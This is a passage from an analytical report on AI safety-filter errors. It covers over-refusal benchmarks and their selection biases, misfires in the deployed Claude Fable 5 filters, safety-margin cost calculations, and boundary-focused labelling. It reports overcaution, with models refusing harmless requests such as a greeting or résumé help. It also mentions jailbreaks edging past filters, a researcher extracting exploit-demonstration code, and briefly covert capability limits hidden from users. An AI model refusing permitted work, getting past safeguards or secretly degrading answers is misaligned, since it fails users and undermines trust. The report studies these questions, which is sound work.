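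It is harder to say how close these prompts are to the policy's line. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) compared the internal states they produce in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the states produced by clearly harmless and clearly harmful prompts. The states for the full collection lay near those for the harmless prompts, and the states for the hard subset lay nearer those for the harmful prompts. This fits the idea that errors gather near a boundary, but that boundary is the one the model learned. A model that mistakes a harmless prompt for a harmful one would show the same pattern, however far the prompt is from the policy's line.

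Some of the hard prompts may also be on the forbidden side. When Cui and colleagues compared the three-model vote with expert labels, the vote passed 16% of the harmful prompts. If a tenth of the rewritten prompts were harmful to begin with, which the team considers an upper limit, the share left after the vote would be

$$\frac{100 \times 0.16}{900 \times 0.96 + 100 \times 0.16} \approx 1.8\%$$

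That is about 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Models are presumably more likely to refuse a prompt that really is harmful, so choosing the prompts that several models refused would pick out such mistakes. We can't tell from these figures how many ended up in the subset, but a model that refused none of it might be answering prompts it should refuse.

### Does refusing more harm mean refusing more of everything?

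Among the 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones. Cui and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.89 between the two, where 1 would mean that both tests rank the models identically and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. They conclude that, for most models, greater safety comes with more over-refusal.

The figure comes from the hard subset rather than the full 80,000 prompts, and any mislabelled harmful prompts in that subset would push it up. The 32 models also belong to eight families whose members share much of their training, so they provide fewer than 32 independent comparisons.

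Experiments on a single model are better evidence that the trade-off is real. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for answers that were both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more of the harmful prompts and around 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large refused around 20% more of the harmful prompts and around 10% more of the harmless ones. In the XSTest results, the trade-off was much more favorable for Mistral 7B, whose safety prompt raised full refusals by 64 percentage points on unsafe questions and by about 9 on harmless ones.

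*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), a newer and larger comparison, found no such relationship. It gave 72 models harmful instructions for a robot that looks after patients, along with a paired set of harmless ones. The correlation between the share of harmful instructions a model carried out and the share of harmless ones it refused was −0.099, which is indistinguishable from zero. A trade-off would have produced a strong negative correlation. On average the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%, more than other Claude models.

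The two results may be compatible. Making a model stricter moves its threshold, which mostly changes its verdicts on cases near the threshold. The trade-off would then be strong on a test made of prompts that are difficult for models and weak on a test made of clearer instructions. The models in the second study are also newer and may be better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

### Health questions and doubtful labels

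In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the OR-Bench approach to health. They collected 2,306 harmful prompts from seven existing collections and had the language model Kimi K2 rewrite them into 39,886 new ones. They kept the 31,920 that at least four of seven guard models classified as harmless. The benchmark's tiers depend on how many of the 30 tested models refused a prompt, although the paper presents the benchmark as covering different levels of ambiguity. Fewer than four refusals made a prompt easy, five to nine made it medium, and ten or more made it hard.

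The headline refusal rate of up to 80% on the hard tier comes from one model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which refused 81.1%. GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 50.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 49.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 46.9%. Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused only 0.1%, but it also refused fewer harmful prompts than the GPT and Gemini models. Four of the five medical models refused less than 15%, and they too refused fewer harmful prompts.

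Some of these refusals are probably not errors. The researchers instructed Kimi K2 to rewrite harmful prompts in innocuous language while keeping their intention. One rewritten prompt is a request for "a scheme for reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story", which seems to be a request to make images of someone's skin support a false finding. Fifteen models refused it, and the researchers count all fifteen refusals as errors. They also had Grok 4 judge the intent behind the hard prompts, and they reported results for a "malicious" category even though the set is supposed to be entirely benign.

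The refusal counts are also uncertain. Zhang, Huang and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. Röttger and colleagues had tried this on XSTest, where it put GPT-4's refusal rate at 13.2%. People who read the answers put the rate at 8.4%, counting both full and partial refusals. One answer that the phrase search counted as a refusal began by saying sorry about the user's dead hamster. The method is especially unsuited to GPT-5, because OpenAI trained it to give safe partial answers, which can contain the same phrases. In the health study, GPT models had high rates of both refusals and useful answers, which would be odd if most of the refusals were outright.

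### When a rewording changes the answer

Another way to look for errors near the learned boundary is to reword a request without changing its meaning. If the model answers one version and refuses another, its boundary runs between them, but the policy's boundary can't, because the meaning is the same. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, took 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar collections and generated five paraphrases of each. They kept a paraphrase if it scored at least 0.60 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning (1 would be a perfect match), its wording differed enough, and automatic safety checks gave it a middling risk score.

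They didn't count how many groups of paraphrases received mixed verdicts. Instead, they took each refused prompt $r$, found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, and computed a score for each pair:

$$CS(a, r) = 0.4\,D + 0.1\,P + 0.5\,U$$

Here $a$ is the answered prompt, $D$ is the difference between the model's internal representations of the words, $P$ is the difference in the probability the model assigned to each word, and $U$ is the difference in how improbable the prompt as a whole was under the model. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose average score over the five pairs is 0.75 or more.

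| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion rate among refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 refused 500, but their confusion rates were very different. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Mistral's refusals contradict its other answers far more often. They may be right, but the score measures contradiction only indirectly. It rises as the model processes the two prompts more differently, so a high score could also mean that the "paraphrases" weren't very close in meaning. Prompts with a similarity of 0.60 can still have real differences in meaning, and the five neighbours can come from anywhere in the collection, not just from the same group of paraphrases.

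The study also split Mistral's refusals by risk score. Among close paraphrases with little shared wording, the model refused 9.8% of the riskier prompts and 6.4% of the less risky ones. This difference is consistent with errors gathering near the line, but it rests on about 18 refusals out of 183 prompts and 11 out of 171, so it could easily be chance. The two groups' confusion rates were nearly equal, at 27.8% and 27.3%. Anonto and colleagues argue that refusals of risky prompts are more consistent. However, the groups with high confusion rates were the ones whose wording overlapped most with the original prompt, so wording may explain the pattern as well as risk does.

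### Forbidden cases that get through

Most of these studies concern harmless prompts, and there is less evidence on misses. XSTest's unsafe questions are clearly unsafe by design. OR-Bench's harmful prompts may be closer to the line, because they include rewritten prompts that failed the vote on harmlessness. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 62% of them. But the models ranked almost identically on these prompts and on the blatant ones in AdvBench (correlation 0.991), so the harder set doesn't seem to reveal weaknesses in particular models that AdvBench doesn't.

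Kang and colleagues tested guard models more broadly. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 published policies in eight fields, including finance, law and social media. For each rule, language models wrote examples that broke it and matching examples on the same subject that complied with it. On average, the 19 guard models caught 47.9% of the violations in the social media examples, and 70.1% of the examples they flagged were violations. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, a model with those averages would miss 52% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 20% of the safe ones.

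Kang and colleagues also found that deliberate attempts to get forbidden requests past the guard models succeeded less often for practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits outright than for risks that it regulates less strictly. This fits a threshold model, in which a request far past the line has further to move before the classifier lets it through. But the comparison grades whole categories by legal status rather than individual requests by harmfulness. It also includes only requests that five of the guard models had all caught beforehand, so it doesn't give their ordinary miss rates.

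Missing training examples explain many of the misses more simply than distance from the line does. OpenAI's text moderation service caught none of the violations in finance or law, and Cui and colleagues had noted that OpenAI's moderation service has no categories for illegal or unethical activities. Under Instagram's policy, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. Across four generations of Meta's LlamaGuard, F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. Misinformation is unlikely to have moved away from the line in that time, so Meta probably broadened what it trained the model to look for. Errors can gather wherever examples are missing, and if the training set left out a rule, blatant violations of it are as easy to miss as mild ones.

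### Do these benchmarks choose their own results?

The most serious objection to the over-refusal results is that researchers picked many of the prompts because models refused them. Chance alone can make such a set look difficult. Suppose each of ten models refuses 6% of 80,000 harmless prompts at random. About 1,500 prompts will then have at least three refusals. The ten models will have refused 31% of these prompts on average, but an eleventh model that also refuses at random at the same rate, and wasn't used to select the prompts, will refuse 6% of them.

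The health benchmark's selection rule largely determines the refusal rate in its hard tier. A prompt is in that tier only if at least ten of the 30 tested models refused it, so the models' average refusal rate there can't be lower than 33%. The published figures average 42%. FalseReject uses a weaker filter. One language model writes a question and revises it in response to criticism from another, and the question is kept only if at least one model in a pool refuses it and it passes a further check for harmlessness. People then reviewed the test set questions, so the labels are more trustworthy than those in the health study. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer than half of these questions, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 87.5%.

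Zhang, Xu and colleagues also measured how much the choice of prompts matters by running the same models on several benchmarks. On average, the models refused 40.5% of the questions in FalseReject, 12.1% in XSTest and 6.2% in OR-Bench. The XSTest rate is about twice the OR-Bench rate even though Röttger and colleagues wrote the XSTest questions by hand to fit their ten types, so over-refusal isn't just a product of filtering questions by refusals. The XSTest questions are still selected in a sense, because they are meant to sound dangerous, and Röttger and colleagues admit that some, such as those about discrimination against nonsensical groups, are unlikely to come up in normal use.

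Another check is to look at models that weren't used to choose the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out while Cui and colleagues were developing OR-Bench, still refused 43.8% of the hard subset, far more than chance selection would produce. Llama 3.1 70B refused only 3.0%, so the subset isn't equally hard for every model. Selection also affects comparisons between models less than it affects absolute refusal rates. Within most families, models ranked in the same order on the hard subset as on all 80,000 prompts, and Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as the better guide to normal use.

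Selection can't easily explain changes in refusals when the training changes and the prompts stay the same. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a basic version of Llama 3 8B on about 12,000 general examples, then repeated the training with 1,300 of their own questions and answers added. The share of FalseReject test questions that received a full or safe partial answer rose from 57% to 99%. On OR-Bench's hard subset, which a different team built with a different method, it rose from 45% to 65%. The added answers also taught the model to explain which readings of a question are safe, so the gain isn't due to labels alone. Still, the OR-Bench gain shows that at least some of the model's refusals depended on what the original training set left out.

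None of this gives an error rate for ordinary use, which also depends on how often people ask borderline questions. If $q$ is the share of traffic near the line, and $e_{\text{near}}$ and $e_{\text{far}}$ are the error rates near it and elsewhere, then

$$\text{error} = q\,e_{\text{near}} + (1 - q)\,e_{\text{far}}$$

Suppose 0.5% of requests are near the line, and the classifier gets 40% of those and 0.1% of the rest wrong. Its overall error rate is only 0.3%, but two thirds of its errors are on requests near the line. So a low error rate in ordinary traffic, like the 0.4% of harmless actions that Anthropic's coding filter blocked, doesn't rule out a very high one near the line.

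The benchmarks give rough and probably inflated estimates of $e_{\text{near}}$ and no estimate of $q$. Measuring both would require a random sample of real requests, with people rating how close each one is to the policy's line before anyone sees which ones the models refused.

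## Where have deployed filters misfired, and how much was deliberate?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. Within two days, users reported that its safety filters had blocked questions about cancer, requests for help with a résumé and the word "hello". Anthropic had warned at launch that the filters would catch some harmless requests and described this as a deliberate choice. Fable 5 is therefore a useful case for distinguishing false positives that a developer knowingly accepts from those that occur because a classifier learned the wrong boundary.

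### What the filters screened

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three subjects that Fable 5's classifiers screen for: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models adds a fourth, the development of frontier language models.

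The biology filter was much broader than its predecessors, which blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic no longer thought that was enough, because the new model could help with real laboratory research and well-resourced groups might want that help. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and it did better than models built for protein work. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore had Fable 5 hand over most requests related to biology and chemistry, and said it hoped to narrow the filter soon.

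The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The filter then uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. For training data, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and added attacks from automated testing systems. The card describes these forbidden examples but not the harmless ones, although harmless examples close to the boundary would do the most to limit false positives.

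Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user of the switch. Developers who used Fable 5 through the API got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better than no answer.

### Harmless requests that set them off

A Business Insider reporter asked Fable 5 how cancer misinformation spreads online and what some of the different types are. The app quickly switched to Opus 4.8, according to the outlet's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic told Business Insider that it had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative" and block most queries tied to biology work.

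Other complaints are harder to explain by subject matter. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), an article in The Register, lists several from Anthropic's public bug tracker. One user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a job as an application security architect. Another asked Anthropic to allow work on laboratory management systems that had nothing to do with research. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched models at the start of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!"

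The greeting was probably not the cause. According to a summary by the software company Hyrax (2026), Famulare blamed the fixed text that Claude Code sends with every request, such as its standing instructions and tool descriptions. Anthropic's later help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, confirms that the filters check everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and search results. But if the fixed text alone had been enough, almost every Claude Code user would have had the same problem, so something specific to Famulare's account may have contributed.

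### How much traffic was affected?

Anthropic said that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes sessions in which the filters were right to trigger, so it is not a false positive rate. It also averages over many people who never mention biology or computer security, so it could stay low even if the filters interrupted every session a biologist had.

Outside evaluators encountered the filters at very different rates, depending on what they were testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected their reports.

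| Material | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's early usage data | under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a mix of ten tests | about 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents | about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

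Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the company's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of those questions.

The switch was also easy to miss because Claude Code recorded it in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. David Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told Business Insider that the safeguards were a good-faith attempt to reduce risk. But he worried that frequent switches to a weaker model would lead the public and policymakers to underestimate what the best models can do.

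### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests a safety margin. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is there partly because classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since many of them get only slightly past a filter, and with a wide margin the material they reach is probably harmless.

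In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | writing ransomware, sabotaging water or power systems | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits | block until there are better ways to limit access to trusted users |
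| Low-risk dual use | scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | debugging, installing patches, studying for a certificate | allow, though the margin will catch some |

The policy's boundary therefore runs between the two dual-use categories, and the margin extends from there into harmless work. Part of this boundary would be hard to learn from any set of examples, because the deciding fact may not appear in the request. A penetration test is legitimate if the system's owner has authorised it. Finding a software flaw counts as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't find it, and low-risk if they could. So the correct label can change when another company releases a better model, even if the request stays the same.

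The margin's first public test came within days of the launch. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work that fell inside the margin.

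Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The company acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging. The trade news site it-daily then reported cases in which Fable 5 wouldn't look for unused code without first switching to Opus. Programmers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed most affected, especially when their files contained words such as "unsafe" or "hook". Both are common programming terms, and "unsafe" is a Rust keyword.

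### When blocking a probably harmless request makes sense

A simple calculation shows when a margin like this is worth its cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $c_{FP}$ the cost of blocking a harmless request and $c_{FN}$ the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and allowing has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Blocking is cheaper when

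$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the filter should block any request with more than a 50% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%. The filter should then block a request with a 2% chance of being harmful, even though 49 out of 50 such requests are harmless. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the average loss is 0.98 units from blocking that request and 1.98 from allowing it.

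Anthropic hasn't published figures for these harms, but its stated reasoning has this form. It describes misuse of biology as potentially catastrophic, while a false positive leaves the user with an answer from Opus, a weaker model. If that is only a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, the threshold for blocking drops from 1% to about 0.2%. A milder fallback can therefore justify blocking more harmless requests.

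The threshold should also be higher for a less capable model, because a miss does less damage. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes safeguards that stop only a narrow set of higher-risk requests on Opus 5 and 5.5. Anthropic lets these models answer more than Fable 5, which suggests that much of the blocking on Fable 5 was deliberate, though the classifiers may also perform differently.

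A poorly known line calls for a wider margin. In the earlier example, the policy forbids requests at 70 or above on a scale of harmfulness, and clear-cut training examples show only that the line is somewhere between 20 and 80. If the developers consider every position in that range equally likely, the probability that a request at $x$ is forbidden is

$$p(x) = \frac{x - 20}{60}$$

If both kinds of error are equally bad, they should block from 50 up. If a miss is 99 times as bad, they should block from 20.6 up, which covers nearly the whole gap. The next table shows the same calculation after three and six of the well-chosen labels from that example.

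| What the labels show about the line | Block from, equal costs | Block from, a miss costing 99 times as much | Harmless points blocked in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| between 20 and 80 | 50 | 20.6 | 49.4 |
| between 65 and 72.5 | 68.75 | 65.1 | 4.9 |
| between 69.69 and 70.63 | 70.16 | 69.7 | 0.3 |

If misses and false positives were equally bad, the developers would aim for the middle of the range where the line might be, so uncertainty alone doesn't create the margin. When misses are much worse, the width of the margin depends mostly on how little the developers know about where the line is. In this example, six labels near the line remove almost all of the false positives without causing any misses. A real filter would gain less, because the request may not contain the deciding facts and because the rule needs accurate probabilities, while guard models' confidence scores are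 often inaccurate.

### The filter that users couldn't see

At launch, the filter for frontier AI development worked differently from the others. Fable 5 still answered flagged requests, but Anthropic deliberately made it less effective on them and did not tell users. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, calling the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said they strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was keeping for itself a tool it denied to others. Hiding the limits also created a practical problem, because people can't report a false positive they don't know about.

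Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and apologised. Its explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one could be narrower and have very few false positives. It is plausible that visible filters need wider margins, because an attacker who sees every block can find the learned boundary by trial and error, and a developer will want some distance between that boundary and anything dangerous. Anthropic warned that the change might bring more false positives for a while, but nobody outside the company could have checked how few the hidden version had. Willison thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely.

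### Telling a choice from a mistake

A chosen false positive is a harmless request that the developers knowingly let the filter block. They can unblock it by raising the threshold or narrowing the subjects the filter covers. A learned mistake is a harmless request that the classifier scores as more dangerous than it is. If it scores above requests that are dangerous, moving the threshold can't fix the error, as in the earlier example with two features, and the developers have to retrain the classifier.

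Flagging the cancer questions was deliberate. Anthropic had announced that Fable 5 would hand over most biology requests, and the filter correctly classified cancer as biology. People can reasonably object to that policy, but the classifier was applying it. The "hello" session is different, since nobody would choose to block a greeting. Something in the surrounding text set off the filter, and if that text was also harmless, the classifier made a mistake.

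It is harder to tell whether the blocks on the résumé and the search for unused lines of code were deliberate. Anthropic considers debugging benign and attributes any blocks in that category to the safety margin. That explanation would fit almost any false positive, so it isn't very informative. Under the cost rule, a margin should contain requests with a small but real chance of being harmful, and a search for unused code has almost no chance of being harmful unless the surrounding files look suspicious. If the word "unsafe" changes the verdict, the classifier has probably learned to rely on alarming words.

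Outsiders who can't see any scores could still test whether wording triggers the filter by replacing "unsafe" or "hook" in flagged files with neutral names, keeping the task the same, and resubmitting them. If many files then got through, wording would be the likely cause. The reports describe a pattern of this kind rather than a controlled test, so the cause remains uncertain.

### The biology filter after retraining

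On 7 August Anthropic announced a new version of the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic says it would otherwise have held the model back for weeks or months while it refined the filter, which would have denied the model to people in every other field.

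The announcement also explains why harmless biology is hard to separate from dangerous biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can present dangerous work as this kind of research, and Anthropic says sophisticated groups know how to do so.

Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate blocked from allowed content and described the harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology could expect far fewer interruptions. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker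 model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

For every 100 fallbacks before the update, there were about 15 afterwards. The other 85 or so must have been requests that the new filter correctly allows or harmful ones that it now misses. Anthropic says it verified that the filter would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it didn't publish a miss rate. Its diagram shows the boundary moving towards the harmful side, which alone would tend to let more harmful requests through. Anthropic also credits a better ability to tell harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could reduce false positives without letting more harmful requests through. Only the miss rates of both versions on the same dangerous requests would show how much each change contributed.

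The figures Anthropic has published on misses are good, but they cover cybersecurity rather than biology, and mostly very clear cases. The *System Card* reports that the filter failed to flag three of 410 runs (0.7%) on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build working attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. In the runs it flagged, the filter took 27 turns on average to react. An outside tester also found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single-message requests.

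Still, much of the improvement probably came from the classifier getting better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones. Questions about symptoms and lab results are far from weapons research, so a filter should be able to allow them without missing much real danger. If so, the false positives at launch were deliberate, but Anthropic chose to block questions about cancer because it didn't yet have a filter it trusted to separate them from dangerous biology.

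By September, according to Anthropic's help page, false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier AI development, though the page gives no figures. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests blocked in those three categories even if the model has produced no output, so a user may pay for a false positive. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, where it tells users to expect high fallback rates. The page covers Fable 5 and 5.1 but not Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, so the 85% reduction may not apply to the newer model.

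### Commercial moderation services

Independent audits of other filters show errors that a safety margin can't explain. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial services that websites use to detect hate speech. The services often treated group names, such as "black", as a sign of hatred. They flagged too much counter-speech (replies that oppose hatred) and too many slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. They also missed a good deal of hate speech that used coded language.

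A cautious threshold would explain why the services flag harmless posts, but not why they also miss hateful ones. Errors in both directions suggest that the services give some harmless posts higher scores than hateful ones, as a classifier would if it had learned to react to the names of groups. The threshold still matters because customers often set it themselves, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give them better guidance on setting it.

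## Does labelling the cases nearest the line help?

Retraining a classifier that has learned the wrong boundary usually requires new labels. Good labels are expensive, so it makes sense to label the cases whose verdicts are least clear. Published gains from this approach, called boundary-focused sampling, range from large to barely measurable. It has helped most where forbidden cases were rare and the first classifier was poor. Some of that help came from finding forbidden cases, whether or not they were borderline.

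### How the sampling works

The developers train a classifier on the labels they have and run it on a large pool of unlabelled cases. A selection rule picks the cases where the classifier is least certain. People label those cases, and the developers add them to the training set and retrain the classifier. They repeat this until the results stop improving or the budget runs out.

*LLM on a Budget* (2025) describes uncertainty sampling as the most common selection rule, because it is simple and cheap. If $p(x)$ is the classifier's probability that case $x$ is forbidden, the rule selects

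$$x^* = \arg\min_x \,\lvert p(x) - 0.5 \rvert$$

Some variants handle tasks with more than two labels. Least-confidence sampling picks the case whose most likely label has the lowest probability, and margin sampling picks the case with the smallest gap in probability between its two most likely labels. When the only labels are "allowed" and "forbidden", both pick the case whose probability of being forbidden is nearest 0.5.

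Another family of rules uses disagreement between several models. *SeRe* (2026), a collection of security-related code reviews, sends the cases on which its models disagree to human annotators. A more refined rule, which a method called BALD uses, also takes account of how sure each model is:

$$D(x) = H\big(\bar p(x)\big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p_m(x)\big)$$

Here $p_m(x)$ is the probability from model $m$, $\bar p(x)$ is the average over all $M$ models, and $H$ is entropy, which is one bit at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. If two models both give a request a probability of 0.5, uncertainty sampling on the average would choose it, but $D$ is zero. A label might not resolve anything, because the request may be ambiguous. If one model gives 0.05 and the other 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but $D$ is 0.71. The models have learned different rules, and a label would show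 which of them is wrong.

Well-chosen labels can in theory replace exponentially many random ones, but the savings in practice are usually much smaller. In a general machine-learning comparison, *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) reports a final accuracy of 61.9% with random labelling, 63.4% with least-confidence or margin sampling and 62.8% with BALD. Margin sampling had reached 61.8% three quarters of the way through, so it saved about a quarter of the labels.

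### OpenAI's moderation classifier

Forbidden cases can be extremely rare in safety data, a problem most test collections don't have. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early version of its moderation service. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

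The team scored a large random sample of traffic with the latest classifier and chose cases to label in three ways. It picked some at random and others from the cases that scored above a threshold in at least one category, which were probably forbidden. The rest were the cases with scores closest to 0.5.

Markov and colleagues tested this mixture against random labelling, starting both methods from the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, each method chose about 2,000 cases from 500,000 pieces of real traffic, and the two methods' selections were very different.

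| Content | Share of randomly chosen cases | Share of actively chosen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violent | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Hateful | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Nothing undesired | 96.57% | 59.54% |

A batch of 2,000 random cases would contain about two examples of self-harm, while an actively chosen batch would contain 37. The classifier trained on the chosen cases improved more in every category, and for rare categories the improvement was up to tenfold.

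That is strong evidence for deliberately choosing which cases to label, but much weaker evidence for choosing borderline ones. The high-scoring cases probably supplied many of the violations, and a case that scores 0.98 isn't borderline for the classifier. Markov and colleagues call their strategy quite simple and leave comparisons between strategies for later.

### Google's unsafe advertisements

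A more recent project at Google looked specifically for cases that are easy to confuse. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, start with a language model not trained on the task. They describe the content they want to find, such as clickbait, and the model labels a large collection of advertisements. Fewer than 1% of real advertisements are clickbait, and the model misses many of these at this stage.

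Krause and Chang next cluster the advertisements by similar content, keeping those labelled "clickbait" separate from those labelled "benign". Where a clickbait cluster overlaps with a benign one, the model has given different labels to similar advertisements. In these overlaps, they look for the nearest neighbours with opposite labels and send these pairs to human experts. If there are too many pairs, they favour those that cover more of the collection. The experts may decide that both advertisements in a pair deserve the same verdict, so the pairs are not necessarily contrast pairs.

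Krause and Chang split the experts' labels at random, using one part to fine-tune the model and the other to test it. The fine-tuned model then labels the advertisements again. They stop when the model agrees with the experts as closely as the experts agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

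$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$ and the agreement expected by chance is $p_e$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 5% of advertisements as clickbait and agree on 95% of them. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.47. If each had marked 40% as clickbait, the same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90.

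The experiments used two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model on an easier and a harder task. The baseline models learned from about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, and the others learned from a few hundred expert labels gathered over five or six rounds.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled training examples | about 400 | about 250 |
| Smaller model (1.8 billion parameters): kappa with crowd labels, then expert labels | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.13, 0.13 |
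| Larger model (3.25 billion parameters): kappa with crowd labels, then expert labels | 0.36, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.38 |
| Crowd workers' agreement with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Experts' agreement with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved a great deal with a training set several hundred times smaller. (The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to bigger models in production, for which the post gives no scores.) The smaller model matched its baseline with far fewer labels but didn't improve on it. Krause and Chang don't explain why, but perhaps a model of that size can't represent the distinctions the experts were making, in which case better examples wouldn't help. Even the larger model agreed with the experts slightly less than the crowd workers did.

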